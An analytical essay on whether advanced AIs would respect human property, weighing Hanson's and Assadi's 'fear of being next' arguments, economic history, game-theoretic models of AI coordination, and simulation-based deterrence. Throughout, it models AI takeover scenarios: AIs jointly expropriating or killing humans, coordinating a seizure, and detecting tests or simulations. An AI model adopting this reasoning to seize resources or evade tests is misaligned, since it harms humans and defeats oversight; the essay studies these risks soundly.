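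## Whether AIs would protect human property for fear of being next

AIs might treat a theft from humans as a danger to themselves if the same law protected both human and AI property. An AI that ignored a human's title to land would then weaken the kind of title that secured its own property. This could protect humans even if they made nothing useful and threatened no one. The argument could therefore apply even to people who live off their assets and have no labour to withhold.

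### Retiring among robots

Hanson gave an early version of this argument in a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, which asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want to earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not fear for their lives or possessions. Few would look for a nation of short, stupid and sickly people, or choose one by how its inhabitants answer surveys about their values.

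Hanson thinks humans should choose their robots in the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, because capable robots are good to trade with. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like people who retire abroad, who care more about safety from theft than about a market for their skills. Humans can expect a long and prosperous future, he writes, if robots keep the peace with them by the same law robots use among themselves. In a related post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already let people live in peace with others who look, talk and act differently.

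Comparing humans to foreign pensioners explains what humans would need better than why robots would provide it. A country that robbed its foreign pensioners would lose their spending and scare off new ones, and their home governments might retaliate. Humans with nothing to offer and nowhere else to go could not count on either deterrent. Most locals also expect to live on their savings in old age, so they too want savings to be safe. Robots would need a similar reason to protect human property.

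### Why nobody confiscates Alaska

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi tries to supply one. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, and he wants AIs to have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own things such as land and shares. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he does not assume that AIs will want to buy human labour. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 podcast interview with Filan, he said that these rights make sense only for AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations. He did not think the models of the time qualified.

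Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care somewhat about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because taking Alaskans' property would make everyone else wonder who was next. People work and invest less when they expect to lose what they own, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

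He expects AIs with property to reason similarly. An AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest its wages and spend the proceeds on paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but it would have to weigh that against the risks of a revolution, in which it would have much more to lose than an AI without rights.

Assadi doubts that humans have an instinct for property, so the argument doesn't depend on AIs inheriting one. Hunter-gatherers expect a good hunter to share his kills. They ridicule and shun him if he refuses, and may eventually murder him. On Assadi's account, property is secure in modern societies because it is a focal point that people expect one another to respect. But hunter-gatherers show that a society can settle on a rule that lets the group take what its most productive members make. AIs might settle on a third rule, such as property rights for AIs alone.

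Alaska is also an easy case. Filan objects that Alaskans would fight back and that other Americans are in much the same position. Alaskans also work, vote and pay taxes. American households own well over $100 trillion, so taking everything in Alaska would add less than 1 percent to the other states' wealth, and even a slight fear of being next would be enough to deter them. We can infer little from the example about what the other states would do if Alaskans were idle and owned half the country.

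### What expropriation cost Russia

Assadi cites Russia as evidence that expropriation is ruinous. After the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, they seized banks, factories and estates, requisitioned grain and suppressed private trade, policies now known as War Communism. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

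Markevich and Harrison (2011) reconstructed Russia's national income for these years in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*. The table shows their figures as a percentage of the 1913 level within the later Soviet borders.

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1921 | Fall from 1917 to 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 16 | 78% |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 37% |
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 45 | 44% |
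| Total national income | 82 | 50 | 38 | 54% |

Assadi's figure for industry is about right. Large factories produced 84 percent less in 1921 than in 1913, and industry as a whole produced about 74 percent less. Some of the decline came before the Bolsheviks took over, so the last column is a fairer measure of what happened under them. His figure for wages is harder to check because factories were also paying workers in goods. Cash wages had lost 96 percent of their value by the end of the civil war.

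How much of this damage confiscation caused is less certain, because Russia also suffered a civil war, runaway inflation and, in 1921, terrible weather. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, think that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause, though they say there is still no definitive study. Half of the total decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. From 1917 to 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces where armies fought, but also by 12 percent in provinces that saw no violence. Small workshops fit this explanation less well, because the state took over the smallest of them only in 1920, but their output had already fallen by a third in 1919.

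Russia's experience therefore supports Assadi's claim that mass confiscation wrecks an economy, but it offers much less support for the claim that robbing *idle* owners does so. According to Harrison and Markevich, the economy failed to revive after the fighting mainly because the state took the peasants' surplus grain and gave them little or nothing for it, so they had no reason to grow more than they needed. Those peasants were producers, not idle owners. The closest parallel to robbing idle human owners is the seizure of the aristocracy's estates, which gave land to people who farmed it and won the Bolsheviks some loyalty among them.

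The economy also recovered, although the landlords and bankers did not get their property back. The government began to allow markets again in 1921, and by 1926/27 national income was slightly above its 1913 level. Markevich and Harrison do not consider this a success, since income per head a year later was still about a quarter below where prewar growth would have put it. But people had gone back to producing and trading under a government that had recently robbed many of them. An AI that studied this history might expect stealing from humans to set it back for a decade rather than permanently.

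### How much fear is enough

Neither Hanson nor Assadi calculates how afraid an AI would have to be. A simple model can illustrate it. Let h be the share of all wealth that humans own. If AIs take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has, every AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − h). Let r be the chance that the theft sets a precedent which later costs the AI everything, and assume that its property would otherwise be perfectly safe. A risk-neutral AI, meaning one that cares only about its average wealth, will leave humans alone if

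(1 − r)/(1 − h) < 1, which means r > h.

The last column of the table is for a more cautious AI that values wealth by its square root, so it needs four times the wealth to be twice as well off.

| Human share of wealth (h) | Increase in each AI's wealth | Risk that deters a risk-neutral AI | Risk that deters a cautious AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | above 50% | above 29% |
| 20% | 25% | above 20% | above 11% |
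| 5% | 5.3% | above 5% | above 2.5% |
| 1% | 1% | above 1% | above 0.5% |

If humans own half of all wealth, a risk-neutral AI can double its wealth by robbing them, and even a 40 percent chance of losing everything wouldn't deter it. If humans own 1 percent, the AI would risk all its property to gain about 1 percent more, so even a small chance of ruin would deter it. The added risk needed to deter theft is somewhat lower if the AI's property is already insecure. For example, an AI that already had a 20 percent chance of losing everything would not take half of all wealth from humans if doing so raised that risk by more than 40 percentage points.

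Theft could also hurt an AI that was never robbed, by making the whole economy less productive. If theft permanently reduced the value of all wealth by more than h, it would be unprofitable even at an r of zero. A permanent loss of 54 percent, as large as the fall in Russia's income between 1917 and 1921, would protect humans who owned half of everything. But if the same loss lasted ten years, it would cost an AI with a yearly δ of 0.95 only about 22 percent of the value of its future income. At a δ of 0.99, it would cost the AI about 5 percent, which would protect humans only if they owned less than 5 percent of all wealth.

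In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that AIs will probably end up with most of the world's property in any case, because they will earn more than humans and invest their earnings. In this model, that would make humans safer. The danger is greatest earlier, if AIs become able to seize human property while humans still own a large share of the world's wealth. Humans could shorten that period by giving some of their wealth to AIs, but they would give up part of what they hoped to protect.

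The model also assumes that AIs take everything or nothing, but they might prefer to tax. Alaskans pay federal taxes, and people in other states don't generally see that as a threat to their own property. AIs could adopt a high tax on all landowners, and humans would pay most of it if they owned most of the land. Retired AIs who owned land might object, but working AIs would have little to fear. So even if the fear of being next prevents open theft, humans might survive but be heavily taxed.

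### The obsolescence chain

Assadi argues that even a highly capable AI could be next, because it will one day be obsolete. He describes an economy with humans, who own property but no longer do useful work, and three kinds of AI of increasing ability, labelled A, B and C. If the AIs take the humans' property because humans are useless, the A AIs can expect the same treatment once the others no longer need their work. By then the A AIs will have savings too, so a rule that lets the useless lose everything would also hurt them.

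Filan objects that a society could distinguish idle owners from productive ones. If it robbed only the idle, the others would still have good reason to work. Assadi replies that the A AIs will eventually be idle too, and so in exactly the humans' position. That is a reasonable answer for an AI that wants to keep living off its savings. But an AI that only wants paperclips might avoid ever being an idle owner by giving its property to a newer AI with the same goal just before becoming obsolete, provided it could find one it trusted.

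Some AIs might also remain the best forever. Filan imagines an economy in which such AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker ones do 40 percent, and humans do none. Assadi thinks the best AIs would still hesitate to rob humans, because the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages. How well this protects humans depends on how much they own. If the weaker AIs earned 40 points a year and asked for 5 percent more to make up for the risk of being robbed next, robbing humans would cost the best AIs 2 points a year. That would deter them from taking human assets that yield 1 point a year, but not assets that yield 10.

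Filan adds that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors of Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of themselves, so conquest may tempt AIs more. Assadi answers that a computer is easier to wreck than land, and that weaker AIs might blow up their own data centre before anyone could take it. Small models may also always suit simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the winners would have to build new ones. Filan suspects that very valuable computers would be much better protected, and both men leave the question open. Even if Assadi is right, the weaker AIs' threats to wreck their own computers help humans only if those AIs regard a theft from humans as a warning that they could be next.

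People rarely worry that how they treat animals will affect how stronger beings treat them. Filan points out that humans kill pigs even though this might set a bad example for AIs that will be stronger than humans. Assadi replies that animals don't respect anyone else's right to live. Assadi adds that most people have never thought about the example they are setting, while AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. But Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk, and so have thought about this, aren't vegetarians either.

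Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote a poem regretting that he did not speak out when the Nazis came for others. Niemöller had supported Hitler at first, and became a dissident only when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi draws the lesson that people should defend each other's rights. Niemöller's case also shows how someone can overlook a precedent until it affects people close to him. AIs might be more far-sighted, but they would protect human property for fear of being next only if they were.

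### Upgrades and the end of progress

An AI whose owner or maker could keep upgrading it might never become obsolete. Assadi raised this possibility on AXRP and asked why humans could not keep upgrading themselves too. Filan thinks this would be harder because engineers can inspect an AI's neurons, keep records of its training and design it to be easy to improve, whereas brains did not evolve to be easy to update. Assadi suggests that a digital copy of a human brain might have many of the same advantages, and that upgrading humans only has to be feasible, not as cheap as upgrading AIs.

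If both kinds of upgrade worked, humans would be useful again and would not need the chain to protect them. If only AIs could keep up, humans would be the only idle owners, and no AI would expect to join them. Assadi thinks human upgrades would help, but his argument does not depend on them.

The chain may also break if AIs know when progress will end. Suppose everyone knew the tenth generation of AIs would be the last. It would never become obsolete, so it could rob all older owners without fear of being next. The ninth would expect to lose its savings however it had treated others, so it would have no reason to spare anyone either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth and so on back to the first, just as a known last round undoes cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

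Uncertainty about which generation of AIs will be the last could keep each one from robbing its elders. For example, a generation might be able to gain 10 points by robbing its elders and have savings worth 30 points. If a stronger generation would rob only those who had robbed their elders, the present generation does better to hold back as long as it thinks the chance of a stronger successor is above one in three. That chance would shrink as AIs approached the limits of improvement, making humans less safe. If successors instead robbed everyone, or no one, their predecessors would gain nothing by sparing humans.

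Assadi thinks the end of progress is very distant. He speculates that economies might keep changing even after basic science was complete, because fashions and ways of organising companies would still change. His example is Silly Bandz, animal-shaped rubber bracelets that were a craze in his childhood. The AIs that are best at making them may not be the best at making whatever children want next. Changes of fashion might sustain the fear of being next better than progress could, because they need never reach a final stage. But they would have to threaten the most powerful AIs too, not just the ones that make bracelets.

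Assadi also says that Filan could drop the assumption of progress if AIs wanted to retire. They might like to work for a while and then enjoy their wealth, as some start-up founders do. Filan doubts that companies would choose to build AIs that want this. Assadi concedes that he has no idea whether AIs will want it.

### When only one AI matters

Everything so far assumes that there are many AIs and they need one another. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post argued that a shared law would work only if it also prevented power from centralising. Assadi agrees that a single AI that could kill all humans and then build whatever it needed would have no practical reason to respect property. There would be no other AI to lose trust in it, and it would not depend on anyone else's work.

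Assadi thinks this is unlikely. It could happen if AIs improved their own software in a runaway loop, which requires software efficiency to more than double each time total research effort doubles. He thinks there is perhaps an even chance that AI has recently met this condition, but only with the help of rapidly growing supplies of chips and data. A runaway loop would happen too fast for anyone to build many more chips, so he puts its probability at 5 to 10 percent.

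In the AXRP interview, Assadi estimated the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group of AIs, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy, a problem he said property rights could not solve.

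## Whether AIs could keep rights for themselves and exclude humans

AIs that needed secure property could protect each other's property without protecting that of humans. They could agree that no AI may rob another, but that any AI may take human land and factories. An AI that robbed humans would have no reason to fear being robbed next, because the same agreement would protect it from other AIs.

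Yudkowsky and Soares object that AIs could rob humans and go on trusting each other. They make this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. They also note that humans did not respect the property of dodos, and until fairly recently often ignored the property of people from other cultures.

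Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founding laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board marked with options. They predict that the city's human residents would come to hold almost all the real power, though nobody could say when or how the arrangement would end. They think a world in which humans owned most things and AIs did all the work would be just as unstable.

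However, the hen never had a legal title to her eggs, whereas humans would start with titles recorded in the same registers as the AIs' titles. An AI that robbed humans while the law still protected them would be breaking a law that other AIs relied on, so it would be more like a burglar than a farmer. If AIs first changed the law to exclude humans, they could take human property without breaking it. The hen is therefore a better comparison for a joint decision to exclude humans than for a theft by one AI.

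The comparison with mice is also imperfect. An infant understands no more about property than a mouse does, but adults usually protect an infant's inheritance through trustees and courts, so the strong can look after helpless owners for a long time. But every adult was once an infant, and many have children, while AIs would have no such tie to humans.

### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In the model, two groups can remove a ruler only if they act together.

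A numerical example illustrates the difficulty. If the ruler robs nobody, he gets 2 points from holding power and each group gets 8. If he robs a group, it loses 6 points and he gains 2, because much of what he takes is wasted. Each group then submits or resists. A group that resists loses 1 point, and resistance stops the robbery and removes the ruler only if both groups resist. The table shows the payoffs after the ruler robs group B, in the order ruler, group A, group B.

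| | B submits | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A submits | 4, 8, 2 | 4, 8, 1 |
| A resists | 4, 7, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

A gets 8 by submitting and 7 by resisting, whatever B does, so it submits. B can't win alone, so it submits too, and the ruler can rob B safely. He can even secure A's support by giving it 1 point of the loot. A then gets 9, more than it would get from a ruler who robbed nobody.

If the game is repeated, A may need B's help later. Suppose that both groups resist whenever the ruler robs either of them, and that a group that fails to resist can never count on the other again. If A stays out when the ruler robs B, it saves 1 point now but gets 2 points instead of 8 in every later round, because the ruler can rob both groups once they no longer help each other. A will therefore resist if its δ is at least 1/7, or about 0.14. The ruler robs neither group because it expects them to resist.

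The same repeated game has another equilibrium, in which the ruler robs B in every round and A does not intervene. Neither group can gain by resisting alone, however patient it is. Repetition makes equal protection possible but does not rule out permanent robbery of one group.

Now suppose the ruler is the strongest AI, A is the other AIs, and B is the humans. If the other AIs can remove the strongest one without human help, their own property is safe whatever happens to humans. Humans could threaten never to help an AI that had abandoned them, but the AIs would lose nothing if humans carried out the threat. The threshold of 0.14 then no longer applies, and the AIs have no reason to give up a point to defend humans, however patient they are.

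*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) calls the missing condition inclusivity, meaning that a constitution must serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need. For example, Magna Carta limited the inheritance tax that knights' heirs owed the king, which gave knights a reason to defend the charter.

By contrast, a charter that King John confirmed in 1201 gave England's small Jewish community the right to own goods and move freely. Edward I broke it in 1290 by expelling the Jews. Leeson and Suarez attribute its failure to a lack of inclusivity, since other groups had no stake in it. They describe the community as economically important, but heavy royal taxes had impoverished it by 1290. The case may therefore also show that a group without allies has little protection once it stops being useful.

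Several groups of AIs that needed one another could still protect humans by refusing to help any AI that had failed to defend humans. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) describes law similarly, as a shared standard that ordinary people use to decide what to punish when no central authority makes them do it. If the AIs were patient, a standard that protected humans could be stable, but so could one that protected only AIs, which would spare them from having to defend humans.

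Hadfield and Weingast argue that such a standard works only if it has features like clarity, stability and universality. Universality might not bring humans in, because their theory concerns how to get the people who do the punishing to take part, and AIs might not need humans to punish violations.

### When the strong accept the same law

Powerful people sometimes give up legal privileges that nobody could take from them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) try to explain why in *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*. In their model, everyone can make an effort that benefits the rest of society, for example by working or helping to defend it. Ordinary people make this effort because otherwise others would stop cooperating with them and the state would punish them. Members of the elite are above the law and risk only the loss of cooperation, so they make less effort.

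The elite can choose to make itself liable to the same punishments as ordinary people. Its members then have to work harder, which makes future cooperation more valuable to everyone. Ordinary people therefore have more to lose by shirking, so they work harder too. The elite prefers equality before the law if this extra work is worth more to it than its privileges. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see an example in Japan's Meiji Restoration in the nineteenth century, when elites who faced no serious threat from below introduced some legal equality to mobilise society for national defence and economic development.

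Acemoglu and Wolitzky briefly mention a variant in which the elite's effort consists of not stealing, which fits the case of AI and human property. Suppose that each point of loot the AIs forgo spares humans 2 points, and that everyone has a δ of 0.9. Humans then have more to lose if cooperation breaks down, so for each point forgone they will put in 1.8 more points of effort to keep it going. This effort also benefits other humans, which gives them all a reason to work a little harder still. The table includes that further effect.

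| Gain to each human and AI from one more point of human effort | Gain to AIs from each point of loot they forgo |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 |

The AIs do better by not stealing in the first two rows, where they gain more than the point they give up, but they do better by stealing in the last two. When human work is worth nothing to them, in this model they have no reason to accept a law against robbing humans.

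Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that elites are more likely to accept equality when they can't punish other people harshly, because they then depend more on the promise of future cooperation. An AI far more powerful than humans would have no such limit. On the simplest reading of an older theory by North and Weingast, greater power to expropriate instead makes elites commit more firmly to property rights, because people would otherwise stop investing. That would be better for humans, but only while AIs still wanted humans to invest.

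Among themselves, AIs might easily meet both of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's conditions. They would depend on each other's work, and if they were of similar strength, none could coerce the rest. They could therefore have good reasons to accept common laws even if they had no reason to extend those laws to humans. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) describes a law that covers only some people in this way. A leader's supporters will not trust him to reward them after he has won, so he does better by giving them the power to jointly judge and remove him. This protects his supporters but not the people they defeat.

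Humans would have a stronger claim to a place in a system of rights if they could still fight back effectively. Grossman (2002) argues in *Constitution or Conflict?* that a constitution is more likely to be self-enforcing if no party to a dispute has a big advantage in civil conflict. That condition could hold between humans and moderately powerful AIs, but it is unlikely to hold if the AIs could defeat humans with few losses.

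### How well AIs could coordinate

Assadi agrees that perfectly coordinated AIs would have no reason to preserve property rights, because these rights exist to solve coordination problems. He disagrees with the pessimists about how close AIs could come to perfect coordination.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds for plans to steal. If that proved too hard, AIs could redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or two AIs could jointly build a third to represent them both. Humans could not take part in such a deal, because they would not know how to design a trustworthy mind and could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

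Assadi replies that even fully rational parties can fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. One obstacle is private information, since an AI may be unable to prove how strong it is without giving up an advantage. Another is the commitment problem, because AIs may be unable to bind their future selves. He doubts that reading each other's minds would remove these obstacles, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs could show each other their weights, but humans can scan each other's brains too, and he isn't sure AIs would have the advantage.

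Filan thinks they would. In the AXRP interview, he said that training records and open inspection might make AIs easier to upgrade, and would help even more with coordination, because two AIs could more easily tell whether they were alike.

If several parties jointly built an enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, one of them could hide a back door in it, and a less sophisticated party might not know how to inspect it. The enforcer would also have to be strong enough to punish its makers, so they would need a way to stop it from turning on them. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) describes the same difficulty for human elites, who rely on the state to discipline defectors among them but must also deter it from abusing its power.

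These are good reasons to expect that AIs would still need laws, but they don't settle whom those laws would cover. Humans have never coordinated perfectly, yet their property systems have excluded all animals and, at times, many people. Some of the obstacles to coordination would hurt humans more than AIs. For example, if unsophisticated parties can't inspect a treaty bot, humans will find it hardest to join the treaty.

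AIs also don't need perfect coordination to rob humans. Suppose an AI gains 5 points by joining a seizure that succeeds and loses 20 by joining one that fails. It will join if it thinks the chance of success is above 80 percent. AIs that could only guess at each other's plans might never be that confident. But if an imperfect way of reading each other's minds raised their confidence from 60 to 90 percent, the seizure would go ahead. Assadi's reply holds only if coordination stays poor enough to keep AIs' confidence below such a threshold.

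Evidence from present-day AIs working together may not settle how well later ones would coordinate. Agents from one developer that share a task might organise themselves without being told to, but they may have no conflicting interests to resolve. Their success would be very weak evidence about whether AIs with different goals would trust each other to divide stolen property.

Assadi adds that large differences in coordination skill don't usually lead to theft. Amazon doesn't rob an ice cream seller on a beach, even though it has lawyers, software and procedures he can't match. But Amazon would gain almost nothing from taking his stock, and it would have to answer to courts and police it doesn't control.

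*Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* gives some theoretical support for the view that the courts matter. In its model, repeated dealings sustain honest trade less easily when the traders are of unequal size. If the difference is large enough, honest trade requires a formal institution that punishes cheats. For humans to be as safe as the ice cream seller, AIs would have to maintain such an institution and let it rule for humans against other AIs.

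### How many AIs, and how fast they rise

Whether AIs would need any shared law depends on how many there are, but whether that law would include humans may depend more on how quickly AIs gained their power.

| | Sudden rise | Gradual rise |
|---|---|---|
| One AI dominates | It needs no property law, and humans get whatever it chooses to leave them | Humans and rival AIs have some time to stop it or bargain with it |
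| Many AIs of similar strength | They may write their own law before they own much under human law | They start out as owners under human law, but may later narrow it |

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict whether one AI would come to dominate. They count any number of copies as a single AI if they all work towards the same goal. A million such copies would therefore not need property rights against each other, but two AIs with conflicting goals might need them badly.

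Many AIs could also become one, even without the runaway self-improvement that Assadi considers unlikely. AIs of similar strength might merge, or build a joint successor that combined their goals, to avoid the losses from competing. The coordination obstacles that Assadi sees to treaty bots would make this harder too.

*Guarding the Guardians* offers a reason to prefer many AIs to one. In its model of human politics, rulers can credibly promise to protect individual rights only if they share power more widely than they will later want to. Sharing power means more people will defend the existing order against threats from inside or outside the ruling group. Many AIs that shared power might likewise keep promises that a single AI would break, possibly including promises to humans who held no power. But rulers in the model share more power when investment brings higher returns, so AIs would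 have the same motive towards humans only if human investment still mattered to them.

The more AIs there are, the harder it also is to get all of them to join in a theft. Suppose each AI has an independent 95 percent chance of agreeing to exclude humans. Two AIs will both agree about 90 percent of the time, ten will all agree about 60 percent of the time, and fifty about 8 percent. But if forty of the fifty are enough to carry out the theft, it is almost certain to happen. A large number of AIs therefore protects humans only if a few dissenters can block the rest, for instance by refusing to do essential work.

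Assadi expects a gradual rise, because AIs and humans are good at different things. He wrote around the start of 2026 that the most advanced AIs could beat almost any professional programmer at competition problems, but could not yet fully replace junior developers. Gaps like this may close quickly, but as long as some remain, AIs will not go straight from being too primitive to take part in the economy to being too advanced to need it. He thinks that AIs will meanwhile have reason to hold property under human law, and that later AIs will inherit that system.

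Assadi thinks expropriation is most likely when an extremely powerful and clearly separate society suddenly meets a weaker one. His most extreme example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. He calls this the most plausible case he knows of where total expropriation was clearly in the interests of the people who did it.

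A gradual rise of AI could blur the boundary between AIs and humans. Assadi expects different kinds of AI to join organisations that also include humans, and he asks why a conflict would then set all AIs against all humans rather than one mixed coalition against another. He thinks denying AIs any rights would sharpen the boundary. He points to slave revolts that turned on free people indiscriminately, such as the one in Haiti, where the first emperor, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of all the French in 1804.

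Organisations that depend on both humans and AIs would protect humans better than shared ownership alone. Suppose that humans own 60 percent of a company and AIs own 40 percent. If the company can run without humans, the AI shareholders would gain by cancelling the human shares. They would be more reluctant to do so if the company depended on people who could resign, or on other AIs that sided with those people. As human work became less important, this protection would come to depend entirely on those AIs staying loyal.

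A gradual rise would also give AIs time to develop better ways of checking each other's intentions and enforcing their own agreements. They could exclude humans in steps, first taxing idle owners and then refusing to hear some of those owners' cases in court, without any single change making AIs fear for their own property. Humans could keep their lives and the formal titles to their property but still lose most of their income. A gradual rise therefore makes elimination less likely than a sudden one does, but it leaves humans exposed to heavy taxation unless AIs have a continuing reason to treat them as equals before the law.

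## Sparing humans as a hedge against stronger observers

An AI that could defeat every human and every other AI on Earth might still have to deal with someone stronger. Its developers might be testing it in an artificial world, someone far more capable might be simulating its whole planet, or it might meet an alien civilisation in the distant future. If such an observer would treat the AI worse for having killed humans, the AI has a reason to spare them even when humans can neither punish it nor offer it anything. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), written mainly for an unfriendly AI to read, argues that exterminating humanity would not be in that AI's interest.

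### How small a doubt is enough

Let C be what it costs the AI to spare humans, j the probability that an observer will judge it by how it treated them, and L what a bad verdict would lose it, including any reward it would miss. Sparing humans pays if

C < jL.

Suppose that the AI would lose a millionth of everything it could ever own by leaving humans alone, and half of it if a stronger observer judged it badly. The AI should then spare humans if it puts the chance of being judged above 2 in a million. Even an AI that was 99.99 percent sure nobody was watching would spare them.

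If jL is zero, the fact that sparing humans takes few resources is not enough reason for an AI to do it. Yudkowsky made this point in 2024 against people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. Yudkowsky adds that building AIs with modest wants would not solve the problem, because companies would go on building more ambitious ones.

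Critics replied that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times as much. But he chose the causes himself, so an AI would also need some reason to choose humans. Some critics cite AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that AIs might care about humans a little. Even slight concern could be enough for an AI to spare humans, since doing so would take so few of its resources, though the AI might care about a distorted version of humans that real humans would not recognise. The argument from observers doesn't depend on such concern, because the AI spares humans for its own benefit.

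### What leaving Earth alone would cost

Sunlight may be the smallest part of what an AI would give up by sparing humans. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years of Earth, and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. An AI that wanted to expand quickly would have to start in the Solar System, and Earth already has the factories. The fastest plan might be to turn Earth's whole surface into an industrial base, which would make it uninhabitable.

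Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, treats delay as the likely main drawback of sparing humans. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, because space is expanding. Allowing for alien civilisations that might claim territory in the meantime, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year.

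The table applies the condition to several possible losses from sparing humans, for an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount. The first row treats the Sun's output as the AI's whole income, and the last assumes that a takeover would win the AI everything.

| What the AI gives up | Share of its resources | Chance of judgment needed if a bad verdict costs everything | Chance needed if it costs 1% |
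|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 in 10 billion | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1 in 22 million |
| One year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| A century | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| One percentage point off its chance of taking over | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | no chance is high enough |

The middle rows assume that the AI cares about galaxies it would reach only after billions of years. If it cared mostly about the next few decades, nearly all its resources would come from the Solar System, and losing the use of Earth for even a few years could be a serious sacrifice.

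The last row is the most worrying for humans. One commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that, for an AI, much of the downside of leaving humans alive is the danger they pose, for example by building a rival AI. Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction if they made its victory more certain. He quotes with approval Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. Fear of observers is more likely to protect the survivors of a takeover than to prevent deaths during it.

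### Planets as a reward

Matolcsi traces the idea of using simulations to restrain an AI to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and notes that it appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". An AI is captured in this sense if it suspects that it is in a simulation and so does what it thinks the simulators want. In Bostrom's related "Hail Mary" proposal, builders who can't specify good values would try to make an AI care about what superintelligences elsewhere would want.

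Matolcsi's own proposal is that humans who have built a friendly superintelligence use its help to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. In some of these, an unfriendly AI would take over, and the humans running the simulations would watch what it did next. To pass, it would have to prevent the creation of other dangerous AIs, otherwise leave people alone, and alter its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passed would receive ten planets in the real universe, while one that failed could expect at best a computer to run on.

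An unfriendly AI that took over the real world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. If j is the probability that it is, then by sparing Earth it gains ten planets with probability j and loses one with probability 1 − j. It should spare Earth if 10j > 1 − j, so j must be above 1/11, or about 9 percent. With a reward of 1,000 planets, a j of 0.1 percent would be enough.

An AI might later become clever enough to tell that its world was real, so Matolcsi would require it to change its code before investigating whether its world is real, and would fail any AI that investigated first. He offers rewards rather than threats for moral reasons, and because a clever AI might refuse to give in to threats.

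Yudkowsky and Soares reject a simpler version in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of their book's online supplement. In that version, developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times so that it was never sure it had reached the real world. They argue that an AI would have many ways to find out, and that today's AIs can already often tell when humans are testing them. Matolcsi agrees that humans could not fool a superintelligence with current technology, but his simulators would have the resources of many galaxies and could interfere with the AI's sensors or even its reasoning. That is a good answer to doubts about the quality of the simulations, but an AI might still dismiss the whole argument and take Earth for itself.

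### Trade without contact

An AI might have a reason to spare humans even if it knew it was not in a simulation. An AI that uses causal decision theory considers only what its action will cause, so it would take Earth. With updateless decision theory, it would instead follow whichever policy would have looked best before it learned which world it was in. If humans win in some worlds and reward AIs that would have spared them, an AI might do better on average by sparing humans in every world. This is an example of acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate or affect each other cooperate because each can predict what the other will do.

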